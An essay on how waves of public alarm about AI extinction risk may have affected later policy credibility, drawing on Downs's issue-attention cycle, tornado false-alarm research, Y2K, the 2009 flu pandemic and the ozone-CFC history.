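# Early alarm about AI extinction risk and its effect on later policy credibility

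## How public attention to a risk rises and falls

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, or do such lasting damage that humanity never recovers its prospects. Philosophers call dangers of this size existential risks. The idea has usually interested a fairly small circle of academics, engineers and donors. Three times, however, news coverage of it rose well above its usual level for some months and then fell back:

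- In November 2012, newspapers reported plans for a University of Cambridge centre that would study existential risks, often under headlines about the *Terminator* films.
- In 2014 and 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned publicly about advanced AI, and researchers signed the first widely reported open letters on the subject.
- In 2023, some months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

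Each of these periods brought a wave of coverage. Much of it was sensational, leading with the most dramatic outcome or image and giving less room to probability, timing and uncertainty. This early attention could have helped or harmed the policy credibility of the people and institutions who later needed governments to take the risk seriously. Policy credibility here means the readiness of officials and legislators to act on a group's warnings, which is different from fame or public worry. The attention may have brought these groups money, recruits and a hearing, but it may also have tied their argument to science fiction and used up patience they needed later.

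Political scientists have studied waves of public attention since the early 1970s, mostly attention to American domestic problems, and their work gives some idea of what to expect from such a wave.

### Downs's cycle

The standard account comes from the American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs wanted to explain why Americans had become so concerned about the environment so quickly, when the environment itself had changed much more slowly than opinion about it. His answer was that the public's sense of crisis depends less on real conditions than on the way news media and their audience interact. He called the resulting pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

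1. Pre-problem. A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public is not paying attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public does take notice.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event, or something else, makes the problem suddenly prominent. Alarm comes together with confidence that society can fix it soon, partly because American voters press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution.
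3. Realising the cost of significant progress. People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions. Downs's environmental example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but which people keep buying for the mobility it gives them.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and put the subject out of mind, and others are bored. By then the public is usually discovering some different problem.
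5. Post-problem. The issue enters a long limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. These problems tend to harm a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, so most people have no daily reminder of them. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also unexciting in themselves, or have become so. For example, interest in the problems behind the city riots of the 1960s dropped once television stopped showing riots every night. Excitement matters because much of the public consumes news as entertainment, Downs argued in a passage quoted in Gabrielle Simonpoli's student guide to the theory. He thought concern about the environment would outlast most other concerns, as Power Line, a conservative blog hostile to the environmental movement, has acknowledged.

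Extinction from AI is an unusual fit for Downs's conditions. Nobody has suffered it, so people have no experience of it to keep them paying attention, and AI products benefit many users as well as some powerful companies. It is harder to say whether the subject is exciting. The imagery is vivid, but in 2012 and 2014 there was no event to film. On Downs's account, attention should peak sharply and fade fast unless something new happens.

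Downs also made a more hopeful claim, which summaries of the cycle tend to emphasise less than the decline. At the height of attention, governments may create institutions, programmes and policies, and these "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore get more attention and effort on average than problems the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up early in its "War on Poverty" and was still running in 1972, when poverty had faded as a central issue. But Congress replaced the office with another agency in the mid-1970s, although parts of its work carried on.

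### Tests of the cycle

Downs worked from impressions rather than counts. For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) used the US government's manual to code all 2,071 changes in the structure of the federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. Each change was the creation, replacement or abolition of an organisation. They then compared the busiest decade in each policy area with the results of 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

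The polls covered twelve policy areas. Government reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, and in the following decade in another four, including the environment. It peaked before public concern only in social welfare. The fit is looser for entirely new organisations, whose creation peaked before public concern in three of the twelve areas. Still, the pattern supports the view that governments create and reorganise organisations at or shortly after the height of concern, and seldom before it. The evidence is a correlation, and wars and depressions drove both public concern and government activity.

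The evidence for Downs's more hopeful claim is weaker than it first looks. Peters and Hogwood report that activity in five policy areas was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, but the rise varied widely by area. Defence went from 13 changes in the 1930s to about 49 per decade after its wartime peak, and foreign affairs and welfare more than doubled, while transport rose only from about 20 changes per decade to 22. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, stayed flat at about 16. The Cold War explains the defence figure better than anything in Downs does. It seems that government activity often, but not always, stays above its old level after a peak.

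Peters and Hogwood also qualify the idea that institutions survive, because many survive by turning into something else. In commerce, replacements made up 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76 percent in the 1940s. Governments that do a lot quickly make mistakes they later have to correct, and new leaders bring new priorities. Even so, a second round of debate differs from the first because nobody has to prove that the issue is a proper concern of government, and there are now staff and clients with something to lose.

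Data by the decade cannot show the effect of a wave lasting a few months, and all three AI waves fall within eleven years. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) used a finer measure to analyse 271,854 risk-related articles published by 17 US news outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. They smoothed out seasonal patterns and trends, then looked for days with abnormally heavy coverage. They counted something as a major event only if at least two such days fell within 30 days of each other and concerned the same story. Fourteen events met these criteria. Coverage of them lasted 40 days on average, ranging from two days for a period of tension between the United States and North Korea to 169 days for one of the events connected with COVID-19.

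Neither of the first two AI waves is among the fourteen stories that qualified, though both fall inside the period. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 did not qualify either, and the only technology story that did was the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The sample was American and the 2012 AI story began in Britain, so the comparison is not quite fair to the first wave. Still, it suggests that the early AI coverage was small compared with the stories that dominated the news.

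Other researchers have questioned whether "cycle" is the right word. Reamer and Yeager (2025) review this work in *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species...*. Some issues repeat the stages of alarm and cost several times before interest wanes, and very broad ones, such as climate change, can stay on the public agenda indefinitely. Other issues never attract much attention. Reamer and Yeager found only 35 newspaper texts in four years about the Rice's whale, which scientists identified as a separate species in 2021 and of which about 50 remain. In 1995, the environmental writer Donella Meadows thought she had already watched the press go through two full cycles of hype and backlash on the environment, in which reporters first goaded extremists into dramatic statements and later went looking for doubters.

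Downs's model is therefore best read as describing what often happens to a single burst of public interest, and it does not show that an issue gets only one.

### Policy windows and long-lived institutions

Public attention alone does not produce legislation. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in 1984 that three things develop more or less separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have ready, and the political mood. A policy window is the short period when all three coincide. Kingdon also distinguished the subjects officials take seriously from the smaller set that is up for decision. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011), a textbook chapter on this literature, treats that distinction as basic. If Kingdon is right, a wave of attention that arrives before anyone has drafted a workable proposal can get officials to take a problem seriously,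 but probably can't bring it up for decision. Early warnings about AI would then have had little chance of producing legislation, whatever their tone.

What governments do in such a window can last a long time. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed several issues through much of the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. They found long periods of small adjustments and short periods of drastic change. During the short periods, enthusiasm carries a new policy through, often without serious opposition, and politicians create institutions to pursue it. The public then loses interest and leaves the details to experts, who defend the arrangement against outsiders. In their original proposal for the book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), they wrote that positive feedback, in which a small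 disturbance grows as it spreads, works only briefly but "can affect policy outcomes for decades".

In the 1950s Americans expected nuclear power to be almost free, and the government set up agencies and congressional committees to promote it. Cairney notes that the costs took about twenty years to become clear, and by then the policy was too far advanced to reverse easily. Opponents of pesticides needed about ten years to break up the policy arrangements created by post-war enthusiasm for them.

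These cases involve enthusiasm for a technology. Baumgartner and Jones also describe waves of criticism, which can destroy the institutions that enthusiasm created, as happened with nuclear power from the late 1960s. An alarm about AI is a form of criticism, so their work does not imply that every alarm leaves behind a durable safety agency. Their finding is about how long institutions last once they are built, whether they are good or bad.

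### What a wave can change

A wave of public attention to AI risk has four effects, which are more useful to assess separately because they can move in different directions. Arguments about these waves often treat the four effects as a single "impact".

Cairney summarises a 1972 study by Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, who held that the general public becomes aware of an issue only if it has striking symbolic value, and that technical discussion puts people off. The symbol is often far removed from the original dispute. That would explain the robots in the headlines, since technical discussion would not have reached people who do not read about computer science. The third wave came as the wording of AI news was changing more broadly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that language of warning took up a much larger share of coverage after ChatGPT, and that writers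 more often referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining which ones they meant. Such coverage can raise concern while leaving readers with little idea of what anyone should do.

Officials' trust in the people giving the warning depends on different things than public attention does. Cairney describes much policy as the work of small groups of officials and specialists who share a view of the problem and settle their disagreements in private. Newcomers get in by earning personal trust, and a member who takes a grievance to a wider audience risks diluting the group's influence. Publicity can therefore raise public concern while reducing the warners' access to officials. It can also help them, since officials find it hard to ignore a subject that voters keep mentioning. Earlier false alarms may also make people respond less to new ones, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect.

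The easiest effect of public attention to observe is the creation of lasting institutions, such as research centres, funding programmes, agencies and laws. These matter for credibility because they keep people working on a problem after press coverage fades and give officials someone to consult when attention returns.

Public attention to a risk can provoke organised opposition, the effect that people warning about the risk are least likely to want. Reamer and Yeager compare their own case with that of the North Atlantic right whale, which shows how this can happen. After at least 12 of these whales died in Canadian waters in 2017, governments promised swift action and news coverage rose. By 2019 attention had turned to the cost of new rules for New England's lobster fishery, and newspapers were describing a war between whale advocates and fishers. Public interest in the whales was real throughout,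 but in December 2022 Congress barred the federal fisheries agency from imposing new regulations on the lobster fishery until the end of 2028.

Opposition can follow party lines, but doesn't have to. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists three conditions for an issue to become politicised: people hold opposed positions on it, the media cover it intensely, and the public finds it relevant. Any successful wave of attention brings the coverage and usually some of the relevance, so whether it becomes a partisan fight depends largely on whether someone takes an opposing position.

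### Judging a net gain

A wave of public attention is a net gain if its lasting benefits exceed its lasting harms, compared with what would probably have happened without it. This comparison is difficult because it has to exclude effects that would have happened anyway, such as the opening of a research centre that donors had already decided to fund, or the scepticism of an official who would have dismissed the idea regardless. For AI in 2012, the alternative to sensational coverage was more likely to be very little coverage than careful coverage, and the public would then have first encountered the subject when ChatGPT appeared. People warning about extinction risk might have benefited from having no reputation for science fiction, but they would also have had fewer researchers and no proposals, which might have left them worse off overall.

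Falling coverage of a risk is weak evidence that early warnings lost credibility. Downs's model predicts that attention will decline even for serious, unsolved problems, and studies of newsrooms give mundane reasons for the decline. Harjuniemi (2022), in *A topic among others*, interviewed 18 Finnish journalists who had covered COVID-19 and found that attention fell because they ran out of angles, other stories such as the war in Ukraine competed for space, and vaccines changed the situation. Editors at *Helsingin Sanomat*, Finland's most influential daily, also decided in September 2021 to give daily infection numbers less prominence, reasoning that readers were now living with the virus. These reasons do not imply that Finnish journalists had stopped believing epidemiologists. Bryce and colleagues likewise found that COVID-19 pushed other risks out of the American news, a decline unrelated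 to how serious those risks were.

Sometimes coverage falls because journalists have concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Harjuniemi cites earlier research on an outbreak of avian influenza that lost its news value once reporters judged it a false alarm. Article counts would look much the same if coverage had fallen for another reason. Telling the difference requires checking whether officials then went on consulting the people who had raised the alarm, kept funding the work, and acted when those people later made a specific request.

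## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The worry that early warnings about AI made people less willing to listen assumes a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms weaken responses to later warnings. Researchers have studied this effect mostly with electric shocks and severe weather warnings, and their results conflict. The effect seems real in some settings but less consistent than many emergency managers assume.

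### Shocks in the laboratory

The standard treatment of the effect is *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again, and found that the cancelled threat weakened their fear of the next one. In one version of the experiment, three successive warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz also tried to separate fear from protective behaviour, because someone can be less frightened by a repeated warning and still act on it.

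This work shows that a false alarm can weaken the reaction to a later threat when people have little other information. Outside the laboratory, people can also check a warning by looking at the sky, asking their neighbours or turning on the television.

### Tornadoes in the United States

Tornado warnings provide a large natural test. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Nationally, about 75 percent of warnings are false alarms.

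The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different recent false-alarm ratios. Where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. They controlled for tornado strength, length of advance warning, and other factors. This is the most worrying result in this literature, but they counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

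Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring behaviour. Between 2008 and 2010 they completed 804 telephone interviews with households after 17 severe weather events, usually within three weeks. They asked what people had done during the event and how often false alarms happened in their area, then compared the answers with each county's actual false-alarm ratio over about three years.

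People greatly underestimated the false alarm ratio. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10, about 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above half in most of the areas. The actual ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but their estimates did not. The coefficients imply that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of doing anything in response were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

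It is hard to see how a false-alarm ratio that people don't perceive could change their behaviour. They may learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio. The counties may also have differed in some other way, which is hard to rule out because 804 interviews in 17 places yield at most 17 different false-alarm ratios. Only 11 percent of the households on the call lists took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

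A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found little sign of the effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39 percent, when the actual figure was about 87 percent. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had taken action. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice the false alarms and take shelter.

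Lim and colleagues also asked how a false alarm would affect people's later behaviour. About 58 percent agreed they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 44 percent agreed they would be more critical of future warnings. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude, but no more anger, after a false alarm than during a warning. They were predicting their own behaviour, though, and people tend to predict that they will behave sensibly.

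### Why the results differ

The studies measured deaths, recent behaviour, remembered behaviour and stated intentions, which can all respond differently to the same false alarms. Lim and colleagues also had less variation at the top of the range, since about 30 percent of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm. The effect of a high false-alarm ratio is hard to detect when almost everyone faces one.

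The type of hazard matters too. In 1996, hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina and then came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked South Carolina residents about their evacuation decisions, according to the University of Delaware's *July 1, 1998 Special Presentation* (1998). Trainor and colleagues list Dow and Cutter's study among several that found no cry-wolf effect. People can see that a hurricane was real even if it turned away, so the warning still looks reasonable.

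In Carnation, Washington, by contrast, the siren meant to warn residents of a dam failure sounded repeatedly when nothing was wrong. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, and he told Nautilus that nobody was coming. This is one town's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is what we would expect if people forgive a near miss more easily than a broken alarm.

People's definitions of a false alarm support this reading. When Trainor and colleagues asked for one, 41 percent described a justified warning that did not come true, and 35 percent described a warning that should not have been issued, with some mentioning lies. A forecaster whose warning does not come true can therefore seem either unlucky or dishonest.

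### What happens when warnings give probabilities

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a more controlled experiment. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads, which cost $1,000. If they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $5,000. Salting therefore made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent.

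Most participants also received advice from a computer. The researchers varied how likely freezing had to be before the computer recommended salt, which changed the number of false alarms. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the detailed results from 354 participants, including a comparison group that received no advice.

| Chance of freezing needed for advice to salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
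|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of people who never saw it. Trust rose as false alarms fell, but compliance was highest at intermediate false-alarm rates. The most cautious computer gave too many needless recommendations, and the least cautious one missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality.

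Participants who saw the probability of freezing beside the advice made better decisions, trusted the forecast more and followed the advice more often. At the 20 percent threshold, all three measures improved, although the gain in trust was only marginally significant. In a passage quoted in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to follow warnings.

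The participants were students playing for small sums, and the computer's probabilities came from real forecasts that were fairly reliable. The result still matters for how people give warnings. A forecaster who says there is a 30 percent chance of ice has told the audience that ice will probably not form, so they have less reason to feel misled if it doesn't. Sensational coverage tends to leave out the probability, so readers may later hold the people who gave the warning to a certainty they never expressed.

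Reducing false alarms can mean missing more real events. US forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings and now miss more tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons thinks this trade-off can be worthwhile. Advice to agencies tends to favour better explanation. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), for example, recommends explaining why a false alarm happened and stating the uncertainty from the start.

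### How many false alarms a real danger can justify

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who surveys experts on the technology, argues on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people fear crying wolf far too much. Warnings usually concern very bad events, so they are worth giving even when the event is unlikely. If a disaster would be 100 times worse than a needless alarm, accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent it is worthwhile. Most sensible warnings will then not be followed by a disaster, and treating each one as an embarrassment would discourage people from mentioning real dangers.

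The arithmetic is the same as in the salting game. Suppose a needless alarm does 1 unit of harm, a disaster does 100, and a warning that everyone follows prevents all the damage. A warning is then worth giving whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent, and at that threshold 99 warnings in 100 will be false alarms.

Needless alarms have a cost even on this simple account. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, which *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values at $2.7 billion a year. Grace's ratio already includes costs of this kind, but not the possibility that each false alarm makes the next warning less effective. She recognises that people worry about lost credibility, but she treats the loss mainly as a bad habit of the audience.

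Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 percent of people respond to the first warning and that each false alarm cuts the response by 5 percent of its current level. After one false alarm, 76 percent respond. After five, about 62 percent do (0.80 × 0.95⁵), and after 99, about half of one percent. If damage falls in proportion to the share who respond, a real warning at that point would prevent almost none of it.

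On these assumptions, one real warning can justify at most 23 false alarms. After 23 false alarms, about 25 percent of people still respond to the real warning, which prevents about 25 units of damage, and all 24 warnings together cost 24 units. With a 24th false alarm, the total cost would exceed the damage prevented.

The same assumptions can also show whether a single warning is worth giving. Suppose that another disaster of the same size will certainly come later. A false alarm now would cut the response to that disaster from 80 to 76 percent and so add 4 units of damage, four times the direct cost of the alarm. If *p* is the chance that the present danger is real, the warning is worth giving only if

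80*p* > 1 + 4(1 − *p*)

which means a chance of about 6 percent or more. Without the loss of response, the threshold would be 1.25 percent. A warning about a 3 percent danger is therefore worth giving on Grace's reasoning and not worth giving once credibility counts.

Her conclusion still fails if the disaster is worse, because a larger disaster increases both the damage a warning can prevent now and the damage from a weaker response later. In this example, the threshold never drops below about 5 percent, however large both disasters are. If the later disaster is ten times worse than the present one, the threshold rises to about 34 percent. Someone who expects to need the public's attention for a grave danger should therefore be careful about raising alarms over modest ones.

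The result depends heavily on the assumption that each false alarm cuts the response by 5 percent. If the cut were only 1 percent, the threshold would be a little over 2 percent. If Lim and colleagues are right that the effect is close to zero, Grace's argument stands almost unchanged. The example also assumes that lost trust never recovers, but a correct warning, or a good explanation of a wrong one, may restore some of it.

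Grace proposes keeping detailed records of what people and movements predicted and scoring the predictions. A person who gave a 5 percent chance to each of twenty dangers, one of which happened, would have a good record despite nineteen false alarms. Scoring works for people who make many predictions with numbers and dates. She says that several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model, but that she knows of nobody who did.

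### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A warning can also lose credibility because people acted on it. If prevention succeeds, the harm doesn't happen, and the warning later looks like a mistake. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year 2000 computer bug.

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that this could disrupt banking, power supplies, air traffic and much else. Governments and companies spent several years finding and fixing the faulty code, at an estimated worldwide cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

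Some failures occurred where repairs were incomplete. A hospital laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The US military temporarily lost the use of a system that processed data from spy satellites. These cases show that the fault was real and could do harm, but not that the most alarming forecasts were right.

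Critics of Y2K spending, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, pointed out that countries and organisations that had prepared much less also had few problems. This suggests that some of the money was wasted, but it does not show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything. The less prepared countries often depended less on old computer systems, and they benefited from corrected software that suppliers had already produced for everyone else.

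Unlike most people who warn about a disaster, the engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Anyone could use those tests to judge whether the danger was real, regardless of what happened at midnight, but the public mostly judged it by what happened that night.

### Officials and the 2009 flu pandemic

Research on the cry-wolf effect is mostly about households deciding whether to take shelter, but policy credibility depends on officials and legislators, who can hold inquiries, read the evidence and change budgets. The 2009 influenza pandemic shows how they judge an alarm when the threat turns out milder than feared.

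The World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic in June 2009, after early reports from Mexico suggested that the new virus might be very dangerous. In July the British government published a reasonable worst case of up to 65,000 deaths. The United Kingdom recorded 457 deaths and spent about £1.2 billion on its response. The preparedness paradox explains little, if any, of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, because the virus was milder than planners had feared and vaccines reached most people late.

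Inquiries into the 2009 swine flu pandemic reached different verdicts on the response. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, concluded that the response had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. It also criticised the World Health Organization for not being open enough about its advisers' links with drug companies. A month later Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reported that the British response had been proportionate and effective, but recommended changes to how the government used models and bought vaccines. In 2011 a committee reviewing the World Health Organization's performance found no evidence of wrongdoing, but faulted its definitions and its handling of conflicts of interest. The committee also warned that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic.

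Much of the disagreement arose because some inquiries judged the decisions by their outcome and others by what officials knew at the time. An inquiry is a more careful process than the one Breznitz studied. It can protect people who gave a reasonable warning, but it can also turn a false alarm into a lasting change of policy.

France is the clearest case. Its government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated about 6 million people, and the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, was ridiculed. The state held about a billion surgical masks in 2009, but about 117 million for adults when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. The stockpile shrank partly because many masks had expired and the government had made employers responsible for protecting their own staff. It is also plausible that officials found it easier to let this happen after critics had called the 2009 stockpile excessive.

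### Where the comparison with extinction warnings fails

Weather warnings are frequent, and everyone soon knows whether they were right. A tornado warning covers a specific place for less than an hour or so, and people can respond with one fairly easy action. Warnings about human extinction are rare, usually have no date, and often give the reader nothing to do. A false-alarm ratio of 75 percent is meaningful for tornadoes because there are thousands of warnings to count, but no such ratio exists for extinction warnings.

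Australian bushfires are a somewhat closer comparison, because they cause a major disaster only once every ten or twenty years, although warnings come every summer. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, followed residents of fire-prone areas through the 2011–12 season and found that their fatigue had several components, including distrust, helplessness and a sense of being warned too often. Her results also suggested that media talk about fires during the winter may have tired people before official warnings began. This evidence is tentative, and the tornado studies cannot test whether news coverage has this effect. Experiments on frightening climate messages test whether fear itself discourages people.

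In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as the pesticide DDT, fluoridated water and birth control pills. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he sorted the true warnings from the false and looked for signs that people could have noticed at the time, such as who first raised the alarm and what biases its main supporters had. Officials facing a new danger have to rely on signs like these because they cannot wait decades to find out whether a warning is true.

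Waiting would not restore trust in people who warn of extinction. If the disaster happened, nobody would be left to credit them, and each year without it would be consistent with a false alarm, a danger still to come, or successful prevention. An undated warning can never strictly be proven false, but an official who has heard it for ten years may treat it as false. The people who gave the warning can regain trust only through things officials can check, such as test results and more modest, dated predictions.

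## Ozone: from the spray-can scare of 1974 to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer attracted two waves of public attention about ten years apart. Between them, official estimates of the danger rose and then fell sharply, so the scientists' warning began to look exaggerated. New measurements then showed that the danger was worse than anyone had predicted.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly between about 15 and 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers liked them because they don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. In the early 1970s, CFCs were the propellant in most spray cans and the coolant in most refrigerators. The Lawrence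 Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* describes how repairmen began work on a faulty refrigerator by opening a valve and letting the CFCs evaporate into the air.

Because CFCs are so stable, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Two reactions then repeat:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

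ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. It can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. The main CFCs last for 50 to 100 years, so the damage continues long after people stop releasing them.

A process that nobody knew about in 1974 also destroys ozone over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent, which lets clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds back into forms that destroy ozone within weeks when sunlight returns in spring.

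### The spray-can scare

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their theory in *Nature* in June 1974, and almost nobody noticed. In September they took five copies of a 150-page report to a meeting of the American Chemical Society. The society organised a press conference, national coverage followed, and people asked for about 250 more copies within weeks. According to a projection from the period, reported in History of Information, the world would lose 5 to 7 percent of its ozone by 1995 and 30 to 50 percent by 2050 if CFC production grew 10 percent a year until 1990 and then levelled off.

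Reporters concentrated on spray cans, which accounted for about half of the CFCs used worldwide. In an episode of the American television comedy *All in the Family*, a husband who did not want to bring children into a deteriorating world picked up his wife's hair spray and called it a killer. Viewers who agreed with him could switch from spray deodorant to a roll-on. American sales of CFC sprays fell by more than half before any federal rule applied, and in June 1975 Johnson Wax became the first large American company to announce that it would stop using CFCs.

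Other companies fought the theory, and the industry paid for a British scientist, Richard Scorer, to tour the United States disputing it. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. The promise cost the company nothing at the time, but critics reminded DuPont of it for the next 14 years.

In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, supported the theory but recommended waiting up to two years before regulating. *The New York Times* reported that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while *The Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban. Regulators decided not to wait, and in October Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, described the choice as "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk".

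Sweden became the first country to ban CFC sprays, in January 1978, according to Science Notes (2018). Three US agencies announced a joint ban on nonessential uses that March, and Canada and Norway also acted. Governments had restricted a profitable product less than four years after the original paper, because of damage nobody had yet measured. Butane and propane helped, since they worked in most cans and cost less than CFCs.

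### Falling estimates and fading interest

The Academy repeated its assessment three times over the next eight years. Each report estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed at roughly their current level.

| Report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | about 16.5% (range 5–28%) |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

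These changes mattered for health because each 1 percent loss of ozone lets through about 2 percent more of the most harmful ultraviolet light. The 1979 figure implied an increase of about a third, and the 1984 figure implied one of 4 to 8 percent.

The estimates changed because chemists were still measuring how fast the relevant reactions happen. A new measurement of one reaction in 1977 raised the predicted ozone loss, and later measurements of others lowered it. Modellers also began to include gases such as methane and carbon dioxide, whose increase partly offsets the effect of chlorine. These revisions were ordinary scientific work, but outsiders could easily think that the scientists did not understand the subject.

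Political interest fell at the same time. In October 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a cap on total CFC production, and manufacturers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. Ronald Reagan became president three months later, and his first head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, regarded the theory as highly controversial. The agency did not pursue the proposal. DuPont ended most of its research into substitutes around this time.

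The focus on spray cans led many Americans to assume that the 1978 ban had solved the problem, but the ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioning, foam or industrial solvents. These uses kept growing, and world CFC production was rising again by 1983.

### The Antarctic hole and the treaty

Diplomats kept working on ozone while the public ignored it. The United Nations Environment Programme began treaty negotiations in 1982, and the resulting Vienna Convention, signed in March 1985, committed governments to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the European Community wanted a limit on production capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home, and Europe's limit left its factories plenty of room to expand.

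Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Their ground instrument could not show how far the damage extended. In August 1985, according to the Saint Louis Science Center (2021), the NASA scientist Pawan Bhartia presented a satellite image in Prague that showed its extent. Newspapers were soon writing about an ozone "hole".

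No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. The reports of 1976 to 1984 had estimated slow losses averaged over the whole world, and none included the reactions on polar clouds. Policymakers could therefore learn little from the falling estimates about the most serious damage, which was already happening.

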